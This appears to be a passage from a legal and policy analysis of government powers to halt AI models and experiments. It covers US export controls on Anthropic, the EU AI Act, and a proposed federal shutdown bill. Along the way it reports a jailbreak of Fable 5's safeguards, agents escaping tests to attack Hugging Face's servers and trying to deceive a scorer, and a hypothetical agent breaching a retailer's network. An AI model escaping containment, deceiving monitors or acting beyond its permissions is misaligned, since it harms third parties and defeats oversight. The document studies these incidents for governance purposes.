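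Alameda's council was well suited to decide whether its residents should breathe a little salt spray, but it had a much weaker claim to decide whether the world should study cloud brightening, because people in hotter and poorer countries have at least as much at stake and can't vote in Alameda. Cambridge's council handled its moratorium on recombinant DNA research better. It asked a lay board a specific question about local hazards and gave the board months to hear evidence.

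A city that hosts an AI data centre could refuse to let a company use its land, as Alameda did, but the company could move its computing elsewhere and expose the same people to the same risk. The July attack harmed Hugging Face over the internet, so the location of OpenAI's computers made no difference. The decision to halt such a test belongs with a national authority at least, and the companies and countries that the test could harm need some way to warn that authority.

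## The US government's restrictions on Anthropic in 2026

In March 2026 the US Defense Department declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. In June the Commerce Department forced the company to withdraw its two most capable models three days after their release. Neither department ordered Anthropic to stop research, but the June order also denied some of the company's own staff access to the models.

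### One event, described in two ways

Claude Fable 5 went offline because of export controls on Anthropic that began on 12 June and ended on 30 June. Some accounts describe this event as an interruption to Fable 5, and others as export controls on a leading AI company. The Cato Institute does not name the company, but it cites Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, on using such controls again. Stan (2026), in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, reports that Michael was talking about Anthropic.

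### The order of 12 June

Anthropic had released two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a few trusted organisations could use it, for cyber defence.

At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. "Until further notice", the company needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). It faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not check its customers' nationality that quickly, so it disabled both models for everyone.

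The letter was an "is informed" notice, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the letter's two legal grounds. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia.

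Both are doubtful grounds for the order. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a customer who queries a model receives an answer but never sees the weights or the code, so the company may not have exported any technology. The Commerce Department itself advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. The second ground concerns particular countries, but the order covered Canadians as well as Russians.

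The government's best reply is that a foreign rival can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained about this. But the regulations do not treat it as an export to give a finished program to a foreigner in the United States, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct its source code.

### The evidence for the order

The letter named a danger but gave no evidence for it. According to a Reuters report cited in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026), Lutnick worried that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia might exploit the models.

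Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Fable 5 then identified several software flaws and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic reports that weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration. If so, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the Commerce Department has published no competing results.

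Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. The Wall Street Journal had reported that Amazon's chief executive raised the matter with the White House, but Kessler testified that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). He said that the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation does such evaluations. Yet Anthropic reports that researchers from this centre later tested Fable 5's original and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Strong safeguards may still be too weak for a dangerous enough model, but the department would have to explain why they were too weak here.

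It is also unclear whether Anthropic had a chance to act first. Michael says that the company refused to pull back the model and that the controls followed within two hours. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) mentions no request to pull it back, only "verbal evidence" of a narrow bypass. On 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick about this. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), also asked what tests the department had relied on, whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, and what would end the controls.

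### How the controls ended

Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his second letter, which cites "significant progress" and allows listed organisations to use Mythos 5. The letter also exempts Anthropic's foreign staff for that model, but does not mention Fable 5.

Four days later he withdrew the controls altogether. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that he based the decision on the risk of diversion "now presented" by the models. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company had promised the government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about bypasses, and computing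 power for its research.

The order therefore ended through negotiation, on terms that nobody had published beforehand, but some limits remained. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) notes that non-American organisations still could not use Mythos 5 freely, although Lutnick had announced that exporting it no longer required a licence. Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over wider access, so these limits presumably rested on an understanding between them.

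### What the order did to research

The order mainly affected release. Anthropic could continue to train and test models, and American staff and permanent residents could work on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. For two weeks, its other foreign employees needed a licence to use Mythos 5, and they needed one for Fable 5 until the controls ended. Nobody has published how many people this affected or what work it delayed. Other organisations that had been using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own systems lost access to it for at least two weeks.

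A similar letter could damage research much more. Giving a foreign employee a model's weights probably does count as releasing technology, so the legal argument, though weak for customers, is fairly strong for some laboratory staff. Mayer Brown warns that, on a broad reading, foreign employees who develop or maintain AI systems might need licences. If the Commerce Department sent such a letter about an unreleased model to a developer with many foreign researchers, it would partly halt research under a law that Congress wrote for exports.

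### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), ten days before Lutnick's first letter. The order requires officials to develop secret tests of models' hacking ability and the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". It also sets up a voluntary arrangement under which developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft proposed 90 days.

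The order gives nobody the power to stop a training run, a test or a release. Its section on frontier models states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model. But that sentence only limits how officials may read the section, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, so Lutnick could use export law without contradicting the order.

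He did contradict its spirit. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes him as saying that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". In July Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary path. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that such steps together amount to a licensing system in practice. That fairly describes the pressure on developers, but a real licence would also give them some assurance that they could keep offering a model. Anthropic had tested Fable 5's safeguards with the US government before launch, yet within three days of launch it lost the right to offer the model freely.

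The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies the opposite weakness, which is that a developer can decline to take part. The government may then learn of a dangerous model only after its release, when an emergency order is the main tool left.

### The supply-chain designations

In a contract dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but the company refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In March the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws. The department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

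| | Export controls | Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Department | Commerce | Defense | Defense |
| Stated danger | Foreign military intelligence uses the models | An adversary sabotages military systems | A supplier manipulates how a product works |
| Main effect | Models offline for all users | Exclusion from military work | Exclusion from military work |
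| Result in court | No ruling before withdrawal | Unlawful (27 August) | Lawful (25 September) |
| Status in mid-October | Withdrawn on 30 June | Permanently blocked | In force |

Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the first designation on 26 March and struck it down in August. She found that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes her remark that invoking national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". She also held that the law behind the designation, which applies only to sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", did not cover a company openly enforcing its contract terms. The Pentagon had continued to seek work with Anthropic after the designation, which she thought was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

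A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law behind the designation covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever the motive. The law also required Hegseth to find that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and the court let his finding stand. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the court also rejected Anthropic's free speech claim. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, did not think that honest and open restrictions could justify blacklisting the company.

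The two rulings are compatible because the laws are worded differently. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the appeals court's reading allows the government to exclude any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with the government's needs. However, this power covers what the government buys and does not allow officials to stop a developer's experiments.

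### The export controls and the four conditions

The four conditions of the British proportionality test show where the missing reasons matter.

The government's aim of keeping Mythos 5 from hostile intelligence services was important enough, because by Anthropic's own account the model finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and nearly all human experts. It is not known whether the government also had other motives. Judge Lin's finding of retaliation concerned a different department and a different order.

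The order only partly serves that aim. Excluding foreigners hinders foreign spies, but an American criminal could have used the same bypass, and he would have kept his access if Anthropic had been able to tell American customers from foreign ones. The order would also have prevented little harm if other models offered the same help, as Anthropic claims. Its coverage of Mythos 5 is even harder to explain, because the reported bypass concerned Fable 5's safeguards and only vetted organisations had Mythos 5. The department may have had evidence of a wider danger, but outsiders cannot judge this without seeing its evaluation.

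The department had less intrusive options. It could have exempted the vetted organisations and Anthropic's staff from the start, as it did two weeks later, or given the company a few days to repair the safeguards. A repair period would have left the bypass open in the meantime, which was acceptable only if the danger was small. If Michael is right that Anthropic refused a request to withdraw the model, officials had tried a milder measure first, but the terms and timing of that request are not public.

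It is impossible to assess whether the restrictions struck a fair balance. Their harm is roughly known, since customers and cyber defenders lost the models for two to three weeks. But the department has published neither a probability of misuse nor an estimate of the damage. An 18-day interruption could have been proportionate if it prevented a serious attack on a power grid, but would be harder to justify if it only blocked help that older models already gave.

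### The case for and against executive discretion

Officials sometimes have to act faster than a legislature or court can. An order that took two weeks to prepare would have been useless against the July attack on Hugging Face. The government may also have secret information. If it knew that a foreign service was already using the bypass, saying so publicly could have exposed a source. In June, no American statute specifically covered a released model whose safeguards had failed. Emergency powers proposed since then may fill that gap.

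These are good reasons to act first, but they don't justify months of silence afterwards. When the FDA imposes a clinical hold, it must give written reasons within 30 days. Officials could show secret evidence to a judge or to cleared members of Congress, and the four who wrote to Lutnick had offered to hold a classified meeting.

Retaliation is also hard to rule out because the Commerce Department has not published its evidence. Miller (2026), in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*, reports that the Pentagon renewed its designation in the first week of June, days before the export controls. The timing does not prove retaliation, and the Amazon report gives the Commerce Department a separate explanation for the controls, but the department could answer the suspicion by publishing its evidence.

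The Cato Institute's main concern is informal pressure, in which officials get their way by threatening to use a power whose limits nobody knows. On 26 June another developer released new models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request but without an order compelling it. The company called this a short-term step. Companies can turn to the courts, contrary to Cato's claim, since one of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June and Anthropic won in California. But the controls ended a week after the customer sued, so a short order can do its damage before any judge examines it.

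In October a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told AI companies to report and immediately correct any rogue behaviour by their models. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, traces this instruction to an incident in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes the task force's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

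Michael, one of its vice chairs, then told The Information that export controls were an appropriate way to keep companies in line, and that the president would "act with urgency should there ever be a real issue". The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reports that he would use them against companies that do not cooperate with the government. Refusal to cooperate is a poor trigger for a halt, because it does not establish that a company is dangerous.

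A month earlier, BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes* reported that Michael opposed regulating AI in advance and preferred enforcing existing laws when problems occur. That approach, combined with wide emergency powers, leaves developers unable to tell which finding would take a model offline. It may also discourage them from sharing test results, since a report from Amazon's researchers led to Fable 5's withdrawal. Mayer Brown suggests a partial remedy within existing export law. Once the Commerce Department identifies the technical features that concern it, it could publish a control covering every developer's models.

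## The EU AI Act: exempt research, supervised tests and the Commission's powers

The US government used an export law to restrict Anthropic's models, whereas the European Union has a law written for AI. The AI Act of 2024 sets out who may restrict a model and what they must find first. But its drafters wanted to protect research, so most of its powers apply only once a developer sells a model or puts it to use.

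*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026. It postpones the main rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, until December 2027 or August 2028, and gives new powers to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It does not change the exclusions for research. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, it also does not delay the duties of companies that make general-purpose models.

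### Two exclusions for research

Article 2(6) exempts models and systems from the Act if they are developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. A system is a model together with the software and tools that let people use it. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on any model or system before it goes on the market or into service. According to *Recital 25 No application to scientific research and development*, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, lawmakers wanted the Act to respect freedom of science and not undermine research.

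The exemption in Article 2(6) depends on the model's purpose, so a model that a university builds purely to study how neural networks store facts can stay exempt permanently. Under Article 2(8), a company training a model for sale is exempt during the training run but loses the exemption when the model goes into use. On a plain reading, no authority can use the AI Act to stop an ordinary training run, however dangerous. Other EU law still applies, including the rules on computer crime and personal data.

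The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which means temporarily testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. If a company tests a hiring system on real applicants, an error could deny someone a job. The exclusion therefore protects only research whose effects are supposed to stay in the laboratory. OpenAI also meant the effects of its July test to stay there, and the drafters seem not to have considered what should happen when a developer's attempt to isolate a system fails.

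### Whether internal use counts

Pistillo (2025) concludes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that the Act usually applies to a model that its developer uses only internally, though he calls the question open. He works at Apollo Research, the outside tester that examined Astra.

His simplest argument is that the Act defines "putting into service" to include supplying a system for the provider's "own use in the Union". A company that gives its staff in Paris an agent built on an unreleased model has arguably put that agent into service. The Act also applies to anyone in the EU who uses an AI system under their own authority, and to foreign companies whose systems produce output that people use in the EU.

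The main objection is that the Act applies to general-purpose models only once their providers place them on the market. Its definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before then. Pistillo answers that under recital 97, one of the explanatory notes at the front of the Act, a model counts as being on the market if its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. An agent is a model with tools attached, so nearly any useful internal deployment would qualify.

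The same recital exempts a provider from these duties when it uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. He mentions this exception in a footnote, but a company's lawyers would probably raise it first. Whether writing code for the next model is "essential" in this sense is debatable, because that work is essential to a future product but not to anything the company sells now.

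The company might also claim that its internal model is exempt because it does scientific research. Pistillo thinks this exemption is narrow, and supports his view with EU chemicals law, which distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at products. Scientific research on a chemical takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne a year, while product research may include trials in a pilot plant or in full-scale production. By analogy, the AI exemption would cover a small model that researchers train to deceive so that they can study deception, but not a model that a company uses to make its next product more capable.

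The size criterion works poorly here, because a project as enormous as the Large Hadron Collider is still clearly scientific. EU data protection law also interprets scientific research broadly, to include technological development and privately funded work. Purpose is a better criterion but an imprecise one, since a learning method discovered in a purely scientific study may become the basis of the next commercial model. Still, the word "sole" strongly favours Pistillo's conclusion, because a model used both for pure science and to improve a product has two purposes.

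### Suspending a supervised test

Every EU country must have at least one regulatory sandbox for AI by 2 August 2027, a year later than the Act originally required. Before using a sandbox, a provider agrees a plan with the national authority for developing, training or testing its system there.

Under Article 57(11), a provider must adequately reduce any significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights that emerges in the sandbox. The authority may suspend the testing, temporarily or permanently, or end the provider's participation "if no effective mitigation is possible". Lawyers could disagree about whether this condition applies to both measures or only to ending participation. If it applies only to ending participation, the authority can stop a test while the provider looks for a remedy. That reading seems more sensible for a dangerous test, because finding a remedy may take weeks.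 The article also requires authorities to use their discretion with the aim of supporting innovation, which favours letting doubtful tests continue.

The 2026 amendments allow the AI Office to run a sandbox for systems that a company has built on its own general-purpose model. The AI Office would then have the power to suspend tests. Kaivanto's doubts about sandboxes for general-purpose models would apply here. Participation is also voluntary, so a company planning a hazardous test can stay out. If the AI Office suspended a test, the company might even leave the sandbox, repeat the test without supervision and claim the exemption for research before release.

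Article 60 allows companies to test high-risk systems in real-world conditions outside a sandbox. The company must submit a plan, and if the authority does not answer within 30 days, the test counts as approved unless national law requires an explicit answer. The American drug regulator has the same time limit. A test may last six months and be extended once by up to six more. Participants must normally consent, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The amendments extend this arrangement to AI in products such as medical devices and lifts, and let each country decide whether to allow similar tests of AI in cars, aircraft and machinery.

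Under Article 76, the authority can suspend, end or require changes to such a test if it learns of a serious incident or has other grounds for thinking that the conditions are not met. A failure to obtain consent would be enough, even if the authority has not found the test dangerous.

| Power | Who acts | What the authority must find | What it can stop | Challenge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
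| Sandbox (Article 57) | National authority, or the AI Office in its own sandbox | A significant risk, and perhaps that nothing can reduce it | The test, or the company's participation | National courts, or EU courts if the AI Office acted |
| Real-world test (Articles 60 and 76) | National market surveillance authority | A serious incident, or grounds to think a condition is unmet | The test, or any part of it | The decision must give its grounds and explain how to challenge it |
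| General-purpose model (Article 93) | European Commission | That the measure is "necessary and appropriate", with a stricter finding for some measures | The model's availability on the market | EU courts |

Article 60 would rarely apply to frontier AI. An agent built to test hacking skills, for example, is not high-risk under the Act unless the company intends it for one of the listed uses or products.

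### The presumption of systemic risk

For the most capable models, the Act relies on the concept of systemic risk. The definition, quoted by the AI Act Explorer, covers risks that are specific to a model's high-impact capabilities, can spread at scale, and significantly affect the EU market. That effect can come from the number of people the model reaches or from "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm to things such as public health and security, so a risk can qualify before any harm has occurred.

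Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would need about a month to do this much work. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or of learning that the model will pass it. Companies reserve computing power well in advance, so they may have to send this notice before training ends.

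The provider of a model above the threshold can argue that it is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below it. Because the threshold measures training compute rather than danger, it will include some harmless models and miss some efficient, dangerous ones. But the Commission can change it without a new law unless the European Parliament or the Council of national ministers objects within three months, a period either can extend by three more. California's vetoed threshold of $100 million would have been harder to update.

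A provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, protect it against theft, report serious incidents, and assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from its development. The Commission's voluntary code of practice applies this duty to the model's entire life, including before release. Pistillo quotes the code's rule that signatories will "only proceed with the development" of a model if its systemic risks are acceptable.

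This appears to require companies to stop training when the risks become unacceptable, but the duty would be hard to enforce during training. The amending regulation notes that the code has limited legal effect, and a company that is still training a model can reply that Article 2(8) exempts it. The duty is stronger once the company releases the model, because the Commission can then ask how it handled the risks during training. Knowing this gives the company a reason to be careful earlier.

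### From a request for information to a recall

The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* lists 2 August 2026 as the start date for fines and the Commission's enforcement powers.

The Commission normally starts by asking for documents. Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, it must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline for the request, and the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company beforehand. If the answers are insufficient, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. A panel of independent scientists can prompt this by issuing an alert. The AI Office can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. A European evaluation could therefore avoid the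 main weakness of METR's July investigation, its dependence on OpenAI's invitation and terms.

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission may then request that the company comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These requests are in effect orders, because a company that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

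The Commission can require a company to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk", but to have the model withdrawn, a far more drastic step, it needs only to show that this is "necessary and appropriate". Judges would probably expect at least as much evidence for a withdrawal, because EU law requires every measure to be proportionate. The list also does not expressly include a power to stop training or internal use. The Commission could argue that a pause is a way of reducing risk, and a company could answer that lawmakers would have included such a power explicitly if they had wanted it.

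Companies have more procedural protection under the Act than Anthropic had in June. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* quotes the Act's explanation that they have the rights set out in the EU's general law on product safety enforcement. That law requires an authority to give exact reasons and allow at least ten working days for a reply. In an emergency the authority may act first, but it must then hear the company and review the measure promptly. A similar rule would have suited the export controls on Fable 5.

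Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has also been responsible for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It can open an investigation if it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, enter business premises in the EU, copy records, and seal rooms while it inspects them. It can order a company to preserve data, and it can impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover on companies that refuse to cooperate. The Office can act on its own initiative. If a national authority asks it to act, it has up to four months to say whether it will.

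These powers are strong, but there are few rules to enforce against research. The Act sets hardly any requirements for an agent that is not high-risk, so there may be no breach to investigate. Article 82 allows measures against a system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and most of the rules for those are still more than a year from taking effect. Its purpose is also to make these systems safe on the market or in service.

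No restriction, withdrawal or recall under Article 93 appears to have become public in the first two months, although the Commission does not have to announce requests for information. The EU's courts have therefore had no chance to interpret these powers, and older cases about other dangers are the best guide.

### Precaution in the EU's courts

In February 2000 the Commission published a communication on how it would use the precautionary principle. Officials should first identify a possible harm and assess the science as fully as they can. Any measure they then take should be proportionate, treat similar cases alike, be consistent with earlier measures, and be based on an examination of the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting. They should review the measure as the science develops and be able to assign responsibility for producing the missing evidence. This is a fairly weak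 form of precaution, since it allows officials to decide not to act.

The leading judgment concerns antibiotics in animal feed. Farmers gave pigs and poultry small amounts of virginiamycin to make them grow faster. Scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass their resistance to bacteria in people, making related human medicines useless. In December 1998 the EU's Council banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics as feed additives, although the EU's scientific committee had advised that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk. Pfizer, the only company that made virginiamycin, sued over the ban.

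The court upheld the ban in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (case T-13/99) in 2002. It held that authorities may act without proving that the harm will happen or waiting until it does, if the scientific data available at the time adequately support the risk. They may not act on a purely hypothetical risk, meaning a conjecture without scientific support. The evidence in this case included a Danish experiment on live rats, in which resistance passed between bacteria. The authorities could also depart from their committee's advice if they gave reasons of comparable scientific quality.

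Pfizer also lost on proportionality. The EU test is much like the British one, but in complex scientific matters EU courts overturn only measures that are *manifestly* inappropriate, so they are more deferential than the test's wording suggests.

Two judgments from 2018 show that this deference has limits. In a case brought by Bayer, the court upheld the Commission's restrictions on three pesticides, which were meant to protect bees. In a case brought by BASF, it largely struck down similar restrictions on a fourth, fipronil, because the Commission had not assessed what they would cost. BASF did not have to show that fipronil was safe. An order to halt an AI experiment could be struck down for the same reason if the official who issued it had not considered what researchers would lose, even if there was good evidence of danger.

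The courts might not apply all this to hacking by AI agents. The EU treaties mention the precautionary principle only for the environment, but judges have extended it to health and safety. They seem likely to extend it further, because an attack on a hospital's computers endangers health.

### An escape from a test in Paris

Suppose an American company has trained a model using 3 × 10²⁶ operations, thirty times the threshold, but has not released it. For a month, engineers at its Paris office have used the model as an agent to write code for its successor. They then test the agent's hacking skills on isolated computers in the same office. The agent escapes through a configuration error and reads customers' passwords on a Belgian retailer's servers. Staff stop it after three hours, and it has damaged nothing.

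| Question | The company's answer | The Commission's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the model exempt as scientific research? | The test was meant only to produce knowledge | The model also writes code for a product |
| Did the test come before the model went into service? | Yes, since purely internal use does not count | No, since staff in Paris had used it for a month |
| Was this a real-world test? | No, an accident is not a test | Yes, the agent acted on a stranger's servers |
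| Was it a serious incident? | No, nobody suffered lasting harm | Yes, it may have breached data protection law, which protects a fundamental right |

The Commission should win on scientific research, because the exemption requires research to be the "sole" purpose. The company should win on real-world testing, because the definition refers to testing a system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended the agent to visit a Belgian retailer. Either side could win on whether the escape was a serious incident. If the company is right about that, it has no duty to report the escape, and the EU's incident reporting has a gap much like California's.

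Most of the case therefore depends on whether the month of internal use put the model into service. If it did, the duties on systemic risk apply, the exemption for earlier research has expired, and the Commission can begin by requesting information. If it did not, the Commission has almost no power under the AI Act, even though the agent has broken into another company's computers. It seems strange that the Commission's power over a hacking test should depend on whether the same model had previously been writing code.

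Suppose the Commission wins that argument too. The escape has happened, so the risk is not hypothetical in the *Pfizer* sense, but the Commission must still connect one small intrusion to a risk "at Union level". Evidence that the agent could repeat the attack on many networks would help show this. The Commission could then require the company to keep hacking tests off any computer with an outside connection until independent experts have checked the isolation. A court would probably uphold this order because it addresses the fault that caused the escape and places little burden on the company. An order to stop training the successor would be much harder to defend, as the Commission would have to show that the successor adds to the danger and that better isolation would not be enough.

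Other authorities could act more quickly. French prosecutors could investigate the intrusion, and data protection authorities can ban a company from processing personal data. Italy's authority used this power against OpenAI in March 2023, and ChatGPT was unavailable to Italian users for about four weeks. However, the power exists to protect personal data, so it might not cover an agent that shut down a power station without processing any.

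If the company had run the same test and done its coding in California, the Commission would be in a weaker position. AI Office inspectors may enter only premises in the EU. The Commission could argue that the agent's actions were output "used in the Union" because they took effect on Belgian servers. But the Act describes output as things like predictions, content, recommendations and decisions, and calling the retailer a user of the attack on itself would be strained. The Commission would have leverage if the company wanted to sell the model in Europe later, but much less if the company kept the model to itself.

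## Emergency shutdown orders proposed in Congress and California

The European Commission can order a company to withdraw a dangerous model from the market. No American agency has a comparable AI-specific power, so the Commerce Department relied on export law when it acted against Anthropic in June 2026. A bill in Congress would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to shut down a model after an incident. In November a report to California's governor recommended giving state officials a similar power that they could use before anyone was hurt.

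### Which companies and models the federal bill covers

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, sponsors the federal bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which was introduced on 23 July as H.R. 9917. His draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its servers, so the drafters almost certainly did not have that attack in mind.

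The bill applies to a company that runs a covered AI system, offers the technology to outsiders through a hosted service or a programming interface, and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A system is covered if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The bill exempts companies and universities that run or supply such systems only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

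Suppose a chip costs $2.50 an hour to rent and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second on average. Then $100 million buys 40 million hours, or about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly six times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. If rents halved, a model would need twice as much computation to reach $100 million, so the bill would cover fewer models as computing became cheaper.

If the revenue test applies to each model separately, it would also exempt the newest and least understood models for months, because a model released this year had no revenue last year. Judges would probably count revenue from all of a developer's covered models instead, but the wording is ambiguous.

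The secretary could correct such problems without a new law, because the bill requires annual updates to both definitions, starting within 90 days of enactment. In each update, the secretary must consider the burden on small businesses, the models' capabilities and their relevance to national security. This is better than a fixed threshold, but it makes the bill's figures little more than starting points and lets an agency greatly widen or narrow its own power.

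A company that only publishes a model's weights for others to download would probably not be covered, since a download is not clearly a hosted service or anything similar. That is unfortunate, because once thousands of people have downloaded a model, nobody can shut down every copy.

### What counts as an incident

The secretary may issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill lists four kinds of incident, and the July attack is a useful test case for each.

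| Covered incident | Did it happen in July? |
| --- | --- |
| The model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down | Nobody has reported this |
| The model does something unintended that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage | No deaths, and no public estimate of damage on that scale |
| The model conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | Arguably, since agents looked for ways to deceive the test's scorer |
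| Loss of control, meaning that the model pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend | Yes, since OpenAI did not intend a break-in |

The bill's examples of loss of control are a model disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting such as critical infrastructure, changing its safety restrictions without permission, subverting a monitor, or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. These are only examples, so any unintended goal could count.

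Of the bill's definitions, only the clause on deaths and damage requires any harm. A coding agent that hid a failed step from its monitor would apparently qualify. In OpenAI's simulated replay of its staff's coding tasks, Astra took about six serious unauthorised actions in every 10,000 tasks. At that rate, a million real tasks would produce about 600. Some of these would not meet the bill's definitions, but an official looking for a covered incident could usually find one easily.

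That makes the power easy to misuse. Emil Michael has already threatened uncooperative developers with export controls, and a secretary could threaten them with shutdown orders in the same way. The bill's main protection is that an order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, so a hidden coding error could not justify taking a model away from all its users. But a company would have to obey an order before it could argue that the order was disproportionate.

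### The exclusion for structured testing

All four definitions apply only to events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make a system fail or misbehave. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, so OpenAI would have a good argument that the attack was not a covered incident.

The exclusion covers both red-teaming and "other structured testing," a phrase the bill does not define. The government could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that agents running commands on another company's servers have plainly left theirs. But the definition lists a controlled environment among several extra conditions that structured testing must meet to count as red-teaming, which implies that other structured testing can take place without one. A court might still decide that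 Congress could not have meant to excuse a break-in, but an official who had to act within hours would be relying on a disputed reading.

The restriction to systems offered to outsiders is a smaller obstacle. OpenAI sells access to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, and would easily pass the revenue test. OpenAI never meant to release the other, a research model, but it could still qualify as a covered system if its computing cost enough, because the definition depends on that cost and not on release. OpenAI could argue that it is covered only for the technology it offers to outsiders. A developer that kept all its models to itself would not be covered at all, however dangerous its experiments.

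The exclusion mentions testing but not training. OpenAI's agents first reached the internet in May, during training, so the secretary might have been able to act on that escape, which harmed nobody outside the company, but not on the attack in July.

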